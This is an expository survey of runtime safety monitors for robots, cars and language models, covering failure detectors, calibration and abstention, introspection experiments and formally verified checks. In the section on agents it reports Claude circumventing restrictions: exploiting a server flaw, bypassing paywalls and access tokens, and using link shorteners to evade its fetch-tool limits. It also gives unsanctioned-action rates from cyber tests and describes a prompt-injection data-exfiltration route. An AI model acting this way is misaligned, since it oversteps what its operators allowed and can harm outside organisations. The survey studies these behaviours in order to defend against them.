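Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a two-part monitor called Sentinel. Many policies plan several movements ahead, carry out a few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. The first part of Sentinel measures how much the plans differ where they overlap and adds up the differences over the run. If a robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the total soon exceeds the monitor's threshold.

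The first part misses a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place, because the robot's plans are consistent. The second part sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that has merely stalled rarely needs an immediate response.

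In simulated tests where most failures were failures to make progress, Sentinel's consistency check alone caught only 44% of failures, while its two parts together caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten out of ten is encouraging, but the true detection rate could still be as low as about 74%.

Sentinel needs only successful runs for calibration. Its conformal threshold limits false alarms from the consistency check but provides no guarantee about missed failures. Agia and colleagues also found that comparing embeddings of the scene worked badly when the robot handled unfamiliar conditions successfully. In one simulated task with boxes of new sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs, and all three embedding detectors raised false alarms in every successful run.

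Sentinel's tests used a separate policy for each task. Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, a single large network that follows written instructions for many tasks. Engineers can't collect failures for every instruction a user might give, so the monitor has to work on tasks it was not trained on.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, train a small network to detect failures from the robot model's internal features. Each training run needs only one label, success or failure. The features from failed runs tended to gather in the same region even when the tasks differed, so a detector trained on some tasks might recognise failures in others. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

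In simulation, the better version scored 0.78 at separating failed from successful runs on unseen tasks and 0.81 on familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance. The best alternative scored 0.74 on unseen tasks. The alarm threshold came from successful runs on familiar tasks, so its limit on false alarms doesn't apply to unseen tasks.

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of internal features but need no failed runs. They label each moment of a successful run with the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fit a linear formula that estimates this share from the features. During operation, the monitor compares the estimate with a timetable based on the average length of successful runs. If successful runs average 20 seconds, a quarter of the time should remain after 15 seconds. An estimate of 0.60 at that point means the robot is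 0.35 behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if the gap exceeds its threshold.

They tested several monitors on tasks left out of training, in simulation and on a real arm. The scores measure how well each monitor separates moments after a failure from all other moments:

| Monitor | Signal | Training runs | Unseen tasks, simulated | Unseen tasks, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency check | Overlapping plans | Successes | 0.43 | 0.46 |
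| SAFE, simple network | Internal features | Successes and failures | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, network with memory | Internal features | Successes and failures | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Progress probe | Internal features | Successes | 0.79 | 0.81 |

SAFE's simple version was best in simulation but not much better than chance on the real arm. This may be partly because it was trained on only three tasks in each test, compared with ten in the SAFE paper's own real-robot experiment.

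The progress probe's advantage is uncertain too. Its score for pouring coffee beans was 0.84 when that task was left out of training but only 0.26 when it was included, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't explain the reversal. With ten successes and ten failures per task, single scores are unreliable. The timetable can also be wrong for a new task. If the task normally takes 30 seconds and the timetable assumes 20, a perfect run will appear 0.25 behind after 15 seconds.

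Alarms also came late. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms in simulation, the probe had caught 19% of failures halfway through the run and 64% by the end. SAFE's version with memory had caught 37% and 72% at the same points. These monitors can stop a robot from continuing a failed task, but often too late to prevent the failure.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, try to detect failures earlier by estimating the risk of a movement before the robot makes it. One network learns from successful and failed runs to estimate risk from camera images. A second predicts how the first network's internal description of the scene will change if the robot carries out its next movements, and the monitor also scores the risk of that predicted scene. In one simulated test, ReAP's first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 64% for the simple version of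 SAFE, with missed failures counted as 100%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, was 77% for ReAP and 69% for SAFE. Another monitor had a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines how far internal features are from their usual values with how consistent successive plans are. It needs no failed runs and no second model to predict the future.

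### Pretrained models that write the monitor

All these monitors use a learned model during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes using large pretrained models mainly to assist engineers. A model reads requirements, contracts or records of past failures and proposes a monitoring rule or a safety constraint. A separate formal tool then checks the proposal against a stated property. If the check fails, the tool returns a counterexample, and the model tries again. The accepted monitor runs in a Simplex architecture during operation.

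This plan deals with two of the problems above. The robot doesn't wait for a language model, and engineers can rely on the checker instead of the model's reasoning.

But the property being checked must itself be correct. Suppose a language model generates the rule that a car should ignore any traffic light mounted on a vehicle. A tool could prove that the monitor follows this rule exactly, and the rule would still be wrong at roadworks where a temporary light stands on a trailer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a generated specification can be consistent and still fail to express what the engineers intended.

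The monitor also depends on a vision network to detect that the light is on a truck. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to verify the step from neural outputs to symbols such as "light" and "on", because an error there can invalidate everything that follows. They add that some properties can't be monitored because they depend on hidden states or future events. They also say that thresholds found by testing are not formal guarantees.

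The agenda is most convincing for requirements people have already written down, such as traffic rules and limits on speed or distance. It is weaker for the scenes that led Elhafsi and colleagues to use a language model, because a rule written at design time can only cover relations that a person or model identified beforehand.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to these monitors is that they are as opaque as the systems they check and may fail in the same situations. Elhafsi and colleagues give an example of each problem. The language model once made the same mistake as the car when it classified a billboard with a stop sign as normal, because an autonomous car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Its classification also changed when the researchers reordered the objects in the description of the same scene.

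Monitors that read the robot model's internal features depend even more directly on the system they watch. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that when a few coffee beans spill, those features may change too little for the monitor to detect the spill.

A completely separate model has the opposite weakness, because it has no information about where the policy is likely to fail. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls, and added misleading objects, such as a spatula with a purple head beside purple blocks. The language model flagged 216 of 250 such scenes. The arm failed in 52% of the flagged scenes and 68% of the other 34. The model's judgments about which objects looked confusing mostly matched people's, but its alarms didn't predict the arm's failures.

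The robot model's features seem to contain information that the vision-language model it was built from lacks. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of progress probe to both models. The probe on the vision-language model separated failed from successful runs with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on the robot model. Moving the monitor outside the policy would therefore have reduced accuracy somewhat in this test, in exchange for an unknown gain in independence.

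Sentinel's results suggest combining different signals, since its video check caught many failures that the consistency check missed. But the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that redundant components may share software, calibration or a power supply.

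## Language models judging the limits of their own competence

A language model can signal that it may be wrong by replying "I don't know". If it did so exactly when its answer would be wrong, it would not need a separate monitor for factual errors. Because this signal is a self-report, its value depends on how well the model estimates its chance of being right and how high that chance must be before it answers.

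### Calibration and abstention

A language model, like a monitor, is calibrated if the answers it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. Abstention means declining to answer, usually because the estimated probability that an answer is correct is below a threshold.

Suppose a calibrated model receives 100 questions. It assigns a probability of 90% to its answers on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 20% on the other 20. If it answers everything, it gets 45 + 18 + 4 = 67 right. The table shows what happens when it abstains. The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong and declined answers.

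| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers withheld | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Answer at 50% or more | 63 | 17 | 20 | 4 | 46% |
| Answer at 70% or more | 45 | 5 | 50 | 22 | 9% |

A wrong answer counts as a miss, and a withheld right answer counts as a false alarm. The model's estimates are equally good in all three rows, so a low guessing rate may mean only that the threshold is high.

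If a right answer gains g, a wrong one loses c and declining does neither, the best threshold is c/(c + g), and the model should answer when its probability of being right exceeds it. The threshold is 50% if the two amounts are equal, and 90% if a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains.

Calibration alone doesn't make a useful monitor. A model that assigned 67% to every answer would also be calibrated on these 100 questions, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

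### Training a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied two such estimates in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). For the first, called P(True), the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The estimates were encouraging on a range of tasks, and they improved when the model could consider many of its attempts before judging one. Larger models were also well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format.

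The second estimate, P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer, without reference to any particular answer. The researchers trained models to predict it. It is closer than P(True) to an early warning, because the system can use it before the model answers. P(IK) rose appropriately when the prompt contained relevant source material or a hint for solving a mathematical word problem, so the models had learned more than a fixed list of topics they were good at.

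Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks but was poorly calibrated on them. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because engineers set the threshold using familiar tasks. For example, if they let the model answer whenever P(IK) is at least 80%, half of its answers at the 80% level could be wrong on an unfamiliar subject. Engineers could correct the estimates with a few hundred questions from the new subject, but they would have to know the subject in advance. The taxiing detector had the same difficulty at new airports.

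Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that newer models still sometimes claim knowledge they don't have or deny knowledge they do have.

### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a guessing rate for leading models, which it calls the hallucination rate. Its test, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions on many topics, and models must write their own answers. According to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

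These rates are easier to interpret next to the number of right answers. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. The firm also publishes a combined score, which Artificial Analysis describes as rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring refusals. The scores of both Gemini models match the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If the same formula holds for Opus 5.5, its score of 48 implies that it got about 65% right. For every 100 questions, that gives these rounded figures:

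| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

The last column matters most to a user who can't check the answer they have just received. Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Opus 5.5 ranks first if there is no penalty, Carbon if the penalty equals the gain from a right answer, and Argon if it is nine times that gain.

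The guessing rate doesn't count false alarms, in which a model declines a question it could have answered. The test doesn't show whether a declined answer would have been right, so the questions a model "could not answer" may include some of these. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of the guessing rate in the firm's broader Intelligence Index. This weighting limits the reward for declining too often.

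The rate also doesn't measure calibration, since the models don't have to state probabilities. Carbon gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Argon. It may have learned more facts, or it may answer more often when uncertain, and these figures can't distinguish the two explanations. The test covers only facts, so it doesn't measure whether a model can recognize when a long calculation or programming task is beyond its ability.

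Training can change the rate greatly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher than GPT-6 Astra's. A team that relies on a model's refusals as a safeguard must remeasure them after every update, just as engineers must refit a taxiing monitor when the vision network changes.

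### Testing self-reports with injected concepts

A more basic doubt is whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state at all. Its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so it could produce a plausible description without any access to what is happening inside it. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by creating an internal state and then asking the model about it:

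1. He recorded the model's activations in response to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector that represents the concept.
2. He explained to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one.
3. In the injection trials, he added the vector to the activations in one layer while the model produced its reply. In the control trials, he added nothing.
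4. A second model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the most effective layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 control trials.

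The vectors might have made the model more inclined to say yes. To check this, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the number of yes answers did not rise. The injection might also have made the model more likely to mention the concept, with the report of a "thought" serving only as a way to bring it up. He therefore changed the prompt so that the model could name any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

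These controls are evidence that some of the reports depend on the internal state. But a monitor with these results would miss four out of five injections. If half of all conversations contained an injection, a reply of "I detect nothing" would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

A positive report is stronger evidence, but less so when injections are rare. Seeing no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If that rate were 1% and one conversation in a thousand contained an injection, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine.

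The success rate also depended on whether the prompt told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection gave any sign that the model had detected the concept. A monitor for unfamiliar conditions has to work with a vague question like this, because its designers can't describe the condition in advance.

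Stronger injections did not make the model's reports more reliable. Weak injections often went unreported, but strong ones made the model talk about the concept as if it were real, or produce garbled text. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then showed the injection's effect by remarking that the ocean was calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally described the word as an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model described the word as intentional. Its judgment therefore seems to draw on its earlier activations. This is better than guessing from the text, but a disturbance that alters those activations also alters the judgment.

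Training affects these abilities too. Models trained only to predict text, and not as assistants, raised so many false alarms that they did no better than chance. Some variants trained to avoid refusals also reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same task with a prompt that tells the model to expect an injection in half of the trials. It grades detecting a thought separately from naming it. This is useful for monitoring because an alarm can help even if the model can't identify the cause. In the earlier experiments, Opus 4.1 noticed 9 of 100 strong injections of random vectors, which had no known meaning. Lindsey suspects the model made up the concepts it named but thinks the detections may have been genuine.

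None of these experiments tests whether a model can detect that a question is beyond it. An injected vector for "dust" is an artificial disturbance, but a gap in a model's knowledge of tax law may leave no unusual pattern to report. Lindsey stresses that the setting is unlike anything the models encounter in training or use, and calls their introspective ability highly unreliable.

### Reading the activations instead of asking

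Engineers can bypass the self-report and fit a classifier to the activations. They give the model questions with known answers, record the activations h of one layer for each question, and note whether the model's answer was right. The simplest classifier then estimates the probability of a right answer as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. Suppose the layer has two neurons with activations of 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and b is −0.3. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so p is about 69%. A real layer has thousands of neurons, but the calculation still takes far less time than generating a reply, and engineers can choose the alarm threshold without retraining the model.

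Some evidence suggests that the activations contain useful information. Lindsey cites research that found circuits involved in distinguishing known from unknown entities. One of his own experiments also shows that an outside measurement can find a concept in models that rarely report one. He told models to write a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match increased in every model he tested, although most did badly at reporting injected concepts. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and the researchers knew which vector to look for.

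In the same experiment, the match was weaker when the prompt told the model not to think about the word, and offering a reward for thinking about it had much the same effect as a direct instruction to do so. The wording of a prompt can therefore change what a classifier measures, even if the model's competence stays the same.

A classifier also learns from a particular set of questions, so there is no more reason to expect it to work on new subjects than there is for P(IK). Results from robot monitors that use internal features suggest caution, since SAFE lost most of its accuracy on a real arm, although the progress probe did not.

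### Agents and permitted actions

A language model that works as an agent runs commands, opens web pages and fills in forms. Its safe region includes a set of permitted actions, and stopping to ask for permission before acting outside that set is the equivalent of answering "I don't know".

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its Claude models went beyond that edge on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The report sorts the behaviour into four groups:

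- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them significantly less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September.

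Better estimates of competence would probably not have prevented this behaviour. A model that finds a way round a paywall is competent at the task, so a high estimate of its chance of success would be correct. That estimate would give no warning, because it measures only whether the model can do the task, not whether it is allowed to.

Behaviour at such limits varies with the model and the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test with a difficult or impossible task, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

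The OpenAI result suggests that training can greatly reduce this behaviour, at least in situations like those in the test. It also shows that one kind of restraint is weak evidence of another, since GPT-6 Astra still guessed on about half of the factual questions it couldn't answer.

### Limits enforced by ordinary code

A developer can enforce some limits without relying on the model's judgment. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses the most protective rule for Claude's web-fetching tool, which stops the tool from opening addresses that Claude has composed. An attacker who hides instructions in a document may get the model to put private data into a web address and try to open it, but the tool will block the request.

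The rule amounts to a short check before each action:

1. The program keeps a list of addresses that the user has entered or the search tool has returned.
2. When the model requests a page, the program compares the address with the list.
3. If it finds an exact match, it opens the page. Otherwise it blocks the request.

The check resembles the decision module in a Simplex architecture, but it doesn't have to predict how the system will move. It gives the same result every time, no matter how persuasive the model's reasons are, and an engineer can read it in a minute.

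Such a rule can still have gaps. Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found one in this design, where the tool also accepted addresses from another source. The program had applied its rule correctly, but the rule permitted more than its designers intended. Shortened links can create a similar problem for any rule that checks only the address, since the address doesn't show where the link leads.

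Other limits are hard to write as a comparison. Whether a form is "sensitive" depends on its purpose and on what the user asked for. Blocking all forms would stop the agent from booking a table or registering for a conference. For cases that need interpretation, developers can use a learned classifier in the same position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can recognise attempts that no rule describes, but it can also miss them.

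The limits on an agent may also depend on an assumption about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet, so actions that would have been harmless in the simulation affected other organisations. A few lines of code could have checked the assumption before each run by trying to reach an outside address, without assessing the model.

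Anthropic found the cases only by searching old records. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others with internet access, including one from an incident in January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. By then the January incident was at least seven months old, so the search came too late to stop it, though it could help prevent a repeat.

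## Monitors whose correctness can be proved

An engineer can check a monitor that compares web addresses with a list simply by reading it. A self-driving car's monitor has to work from laser readings and camera images, which is much harder to do in a few lines of code. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a conventional monitor for such a car, one that interprets the sensor data itself, cannot have all three of these properties:

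- **Verifiable:** It is small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** It intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous, so it raises few false alarms.
- **Sensitive:** It prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions, so it has few misses.

A verifiable monitor can be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening. To be both, it has to distinguish real obstacles from harmless readings, which Jackson and colleagues expect to require perception software too complex to verify. The Simplex architecture doesn't solve the problem, because it still relies on the perception system.

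Existing designs fit this pattern. Automatic emergency braking uses radar to detect a car that is very close, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe driving, uses the car's full perception system, so it can be tolerant and sensitive but is unlikely to be verifiable.

### Snow in laser-scanner data

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a LiDAR in falling snow. Snowflakes reflect the laser, so the LiDAR registers objects close to the car even when the road is empty. A simple monitor could count the readings from within a critical distance and brake when their share exceeds a threshold.

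Suppose snow makes 15% of the readings too close, and a motorcycle ahead would make 8% too close. With a threshold of 10%, the car brakes on an empty road in snow and hits the motorcycle on a clear day. With a threshold of 90%, it ignores the snow but also hits a truck that fills 80% of the view. No threshold works, because it would have to be below 8% to catch the motorcycle and above 15% to ignore the snow. (Jackson and colleagues also discuss thresholds of 10% and 90%, but they mistakenly attribute the false alarms in snow to the higher one.) A program that recognises snowflakes could solve the problem, but it would make the monitor more complex.

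### Evidence certificates

Certified control relies on the fact that checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find the factors of 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, the complex controller finds evidence that its proposed action is safe, and a small monitor checks the evidence.

The controller hands over an evidence certificate, which contains the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs each reading with a cryptographic code, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot alter or invent any. In the LiDAR version, each reading is evidence that nothing blocks the straight line between the scanner and the point where the laser was reflected. The monitor checks three things:

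1. **Distance:** Every reading comes from at least the car's stopping distance away.
2. **Spread:** The readings extend across the full width and height of the lane.
3. **Density:** Neighbouring readings are no farther apart than a set limit.

In light snow, the controller leaves out readings from snowflakes, and the remaining readings still cover the lane. If it wrongly leaves out a real obstacle, the remaining readings have a hole at least as wide as the obstacle. For example, if the monitor allows holes of up to 10 cm, it rejects a certificate that leaves out an obstacle 30 cm wide.

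The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to represent snow. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti when the path was clear. The researchers then made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificates. By the paper's definitions, accepting the confetti shows tolerance and rejecting the hidden cables shows sensitivity, although its results section swaps the two words. The paper gives no error rates, so the trial shows only that the design can work.

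The snow example is also weaker evidence for the three-way conflict than it seems. A conventional monitor could discard every reading closer than the stopping distance and check the spread and density of the rest. This would remove nearby snowflakes without recognising them, and a real obstacle would still leave a hole in the remaining readings. The monitor would have to sort the readings, but the team's first version of the checker did that too, with little extra code.

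The evidence for this conflict is more convincing for cameras. Jackson and colleagues also built a certificate for lane lines, which neural networks often detect. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed image. On recorded data from openpilot, an open-source driving system, it caught several wrong lane lines, but it also rejected lanes whose markings were faded or hidden behind other cars. The team has not verified this monitor, which has 325 lines of code, including library calls. The certificate makes verification easier, but it has not yet led to a camera monitor with all three properties.

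### What the proof covers

The LiDAR monitor has 32 lines of code. The controller software that prepares the certificate has 2,162, of which 2,064 are in two general-purpose libraries. Without the libraries, the controller has 98 lines, but anyone verifying it would have to verify the libraries too.

For the safety argument, Jackson and colleagues first proved by hand that the code carries out the checks in its specification. They then argued that a certificate that passes these checks rules out any sufficiently large obstacle within the stopping distance. This second part depends on a lemma: if neighboring points on a line are never more than δ apart, every segment longer than δ between the first and last points contains at least one of the points. They proved the lemma by hand and also checked it with Z3, an automatic theorem prover. The paper describes the check as covering up to 100 points,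 but the printed program stops at 99.

The lemma is correct, but the published specification has two errors. The first is that it understates how tall an obstacle can be and still fit between the readings. The readings lie in horizontal rows, and each may deviate slightly from its row's stated height. Suppose the rows are 20 cm apart and the permitted deviation is 5 cm. The paper then claims to exclude any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than 25 cm. But the readings in one row can be 5 cm too low while those in the row above are 5 cm too high, which leaves a 30 cm gap, enough for an obstacle 28 cm tall. The bound should be the row spacing plus twice the permitted deviation.

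The other error is more serious. The certificate lists the rows of readings and the heights of the rows separately, and the specification doesn't require the two lists to have the same length. A faulty controller could supply one row of readings, from the top of the lane, and two heights, for the top and the bottom. This certificate would pass every check, although it contains no evidence about the rest of the lane. Adding a comparison of the two lengths to the code would fix the problem.

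The proof of the code didn't reveal either error, because the code does exactly what the specification requires. The monitor's small size still helped, since such errors are much easier to find in a page of rules than in thousands of lines of software.

### Limits of certificates

Even a corrected LiDAR certificate doesn't rule out thin obstacles, such as a pole or a low cable, because they fit between neighbouring readings. The scanner's design limits how far engineers can reduce the vertical spacing. If its beams are 2 degrees apart, the rows are about 1.4 m apart at 40 m. The monitor also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

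The guarantee still depends on the sensors. A signature proves that a reading came from the scanner, but not that it is correct. The tested LiDAR version did not use signatures. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret key shared by the scanner and the monitor. An open road could also cause a problem, because a laser beam that hits nothing within range returns no reading, so there is no evidence that the path is clear.

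A certificate can also cause a new kind of false alarm. If a bug stops the controller from assembling good evidence, the car brakes even though the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit this is harder to justify when the intervention itself is risky.

Some controllers may be unable to provide evidence for their commands. For example, a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't produce a list of readings that justify each one. Some answers are also hard to check. A program can prove that two networks of points and lines have the same structure by showing which points correspond, but there may be no comparably simple proof that they differ in structure.

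### Deriving a monitor from a proved model

The LiDAR certificate shows that the path is clear up to the stopping distance, but engineers still have to prove that the car can stop within that distance. ModelPlex is a method for deriving such a check from a mathematical model of the system.

A monitor for the safety requirement itself, such as "keep at least one foot from other cars", would raise its alarm too late. As Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out, a car that is already too close cannot go back in time, so the monitor has to reject the command that would lead there. ModelPlex derives this check as follows:

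1. Engineers write a model of the machine's motion and of the commands that its controller may choose. The model can allow many different commands, so the proof covers many possible controllers.
2. They prove that the model never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. To do this, they find a condition that holds at the start, guarantees safety, and remains true after every step.
3. ModelPlex turns the question "could the model have made this step?" into a formula that contains only numbers from before and after the step. It proves each stage of the conversion.
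4. During operation, the monitor inserts the actual numbers. If the formula is true, the safety proof applies to the step.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, demonstrate this with a slow robot in a corridor. The robot is at distance d from an obstacle, has a top speed V and chooses a new speed at least every ε seconds. In the model it can stop instantly. The main part of the derived check for a new speed v is

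(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0.

With a top speed of 2 m/s and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the robot travels at most 20 cm between checks. It may drive if the obstacle is at least 20 cm away, because it cannot pass the obstacle before the next check. If the obstacle is closer, the monitor accepts only a speed of zero.

A car needs room to brake, so its check is longer. Suppose it travels at speed v, its brakes can slow it at rate b, and its controller proposes an acceleration a for a cycle of length T. If the car is still moving at the end of the cycle and the obstacle doesn't move, the command is safe when

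d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms give the distance the car covers during the cycle, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. When the car is 6 units from the stop sign, with v = 2, b = 0.5 and T = 0.1, the monitor accepts any acceleration up to about 4. It therefore rejects an acceleration of 5, as the Simplex decision module did.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a similar condition for a car that follows another on a highway. The car in front may brake as hard as possible at any moment, while the car behind relies only on the weakest braking the model allows. The proof rules out a collision between the two cars for a trip of any length. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

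### When the model is wrong

A command can pass the check and still lead to a collision if the machine or its surroundings don't behave as the model predicts. ModelPlex therefore also derives a check on the observed motion. Suppose the corridor robot chose a speed of 2 m/s when the obstacle was 20 cm away. If the next reading comes 0.04 seconds later, the obstacle should still be at least 12 cm away. If a person has stepped forward and the distance is only 5 cm, the monitor raises an alarm.

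The two checks offer different protection. When a command fails its check, the monitor can replace it with a provably safe fallback before it has any effect. The motion check fails only after something has gone wrong in the physical world, and Bohrer and colleagues do not guarantee that the fallback will succeed once the physical assumptions are broken.

Real sensors also make small errors. Mitsch and Platzer extended the method to sensors and actuators whose errors stay within known limits. If the corridor robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 5 cm, the robot may drive only when the measured distance is at least 25 cm. The limit on the error is an environment assumption, and like any sensor model, it is easier to justify for a laser rangefinder than for a neural network. ModelPlex proves that a given distance is sufficient, while certified control is meant to establish that the path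 is clear for that distance, so engineers could combine the two methods.

A final problem is that the formula uses exact numbers, while a computer rounds them. Bohrer and colleagues' software replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value. If rounding leaves the required distance somewhere between 19.9 and 20.1 cm and the measured distance is 20 cm, the condition may or may not hold, so the program stops the robot. A verified compiler then turns the program into machine code. People still have to trust the sensor drivers, some arithmetic solvers, the theorem provers' core code (about 12,000 lines) and the barrier that keeps the controller from overwriting the monitor's memory.

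### Validation and verification

In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) say that a trustworthy monitor needs both validation, which establishes that it checks the right thing, and verification, which establishes that its code does what the specification requires. The errors in the LiDAR certificate are failures of validation, because the code matches a faulty specification.

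NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes a short specification, and Copilot translates it into C, a language common in embedded devices. Scott and colleagues spent just under a year building CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove that the specification and the C program raise the same alarms at the same time for every possible input. It does this separately for each monitor, which is easier than proving that the translator will always be correct.

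The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and incorrect C code. In one, the sign function should have returned 0 for an input of 0, but the C version returned 1. If a monitor used this function to determine which side of a centreline an aircraft was on, it would treat an aircraft exactly on the line as being to one side. The specification was correct, so few people would notice the bug by reading it.

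One of Scott and colleagues' examples is a thermostat that turns on the heating when the average of the last five temperature readings falls below 18 degrees. If the temperature drops suddenly from 20 to 10 degrees, the average after one cold reading is exactly 18, so the heating stays off. After two cold readings the average is 16, and the heating comes on. CopilotVerifier can prove that the C program has exactly this delay, but an engineer has to decide whether the delay is acceptable.

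In *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020), Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues had already built a translator for another monitoring language, Lola, that adds to each program the information needed to prove it correct automatically. For every specification they tried, they either obtained a proof or found an error in the specification. Verification can therefore reveal some faults in a specification, such as a calculation that may fail, but not a threshold set at the wrong value.

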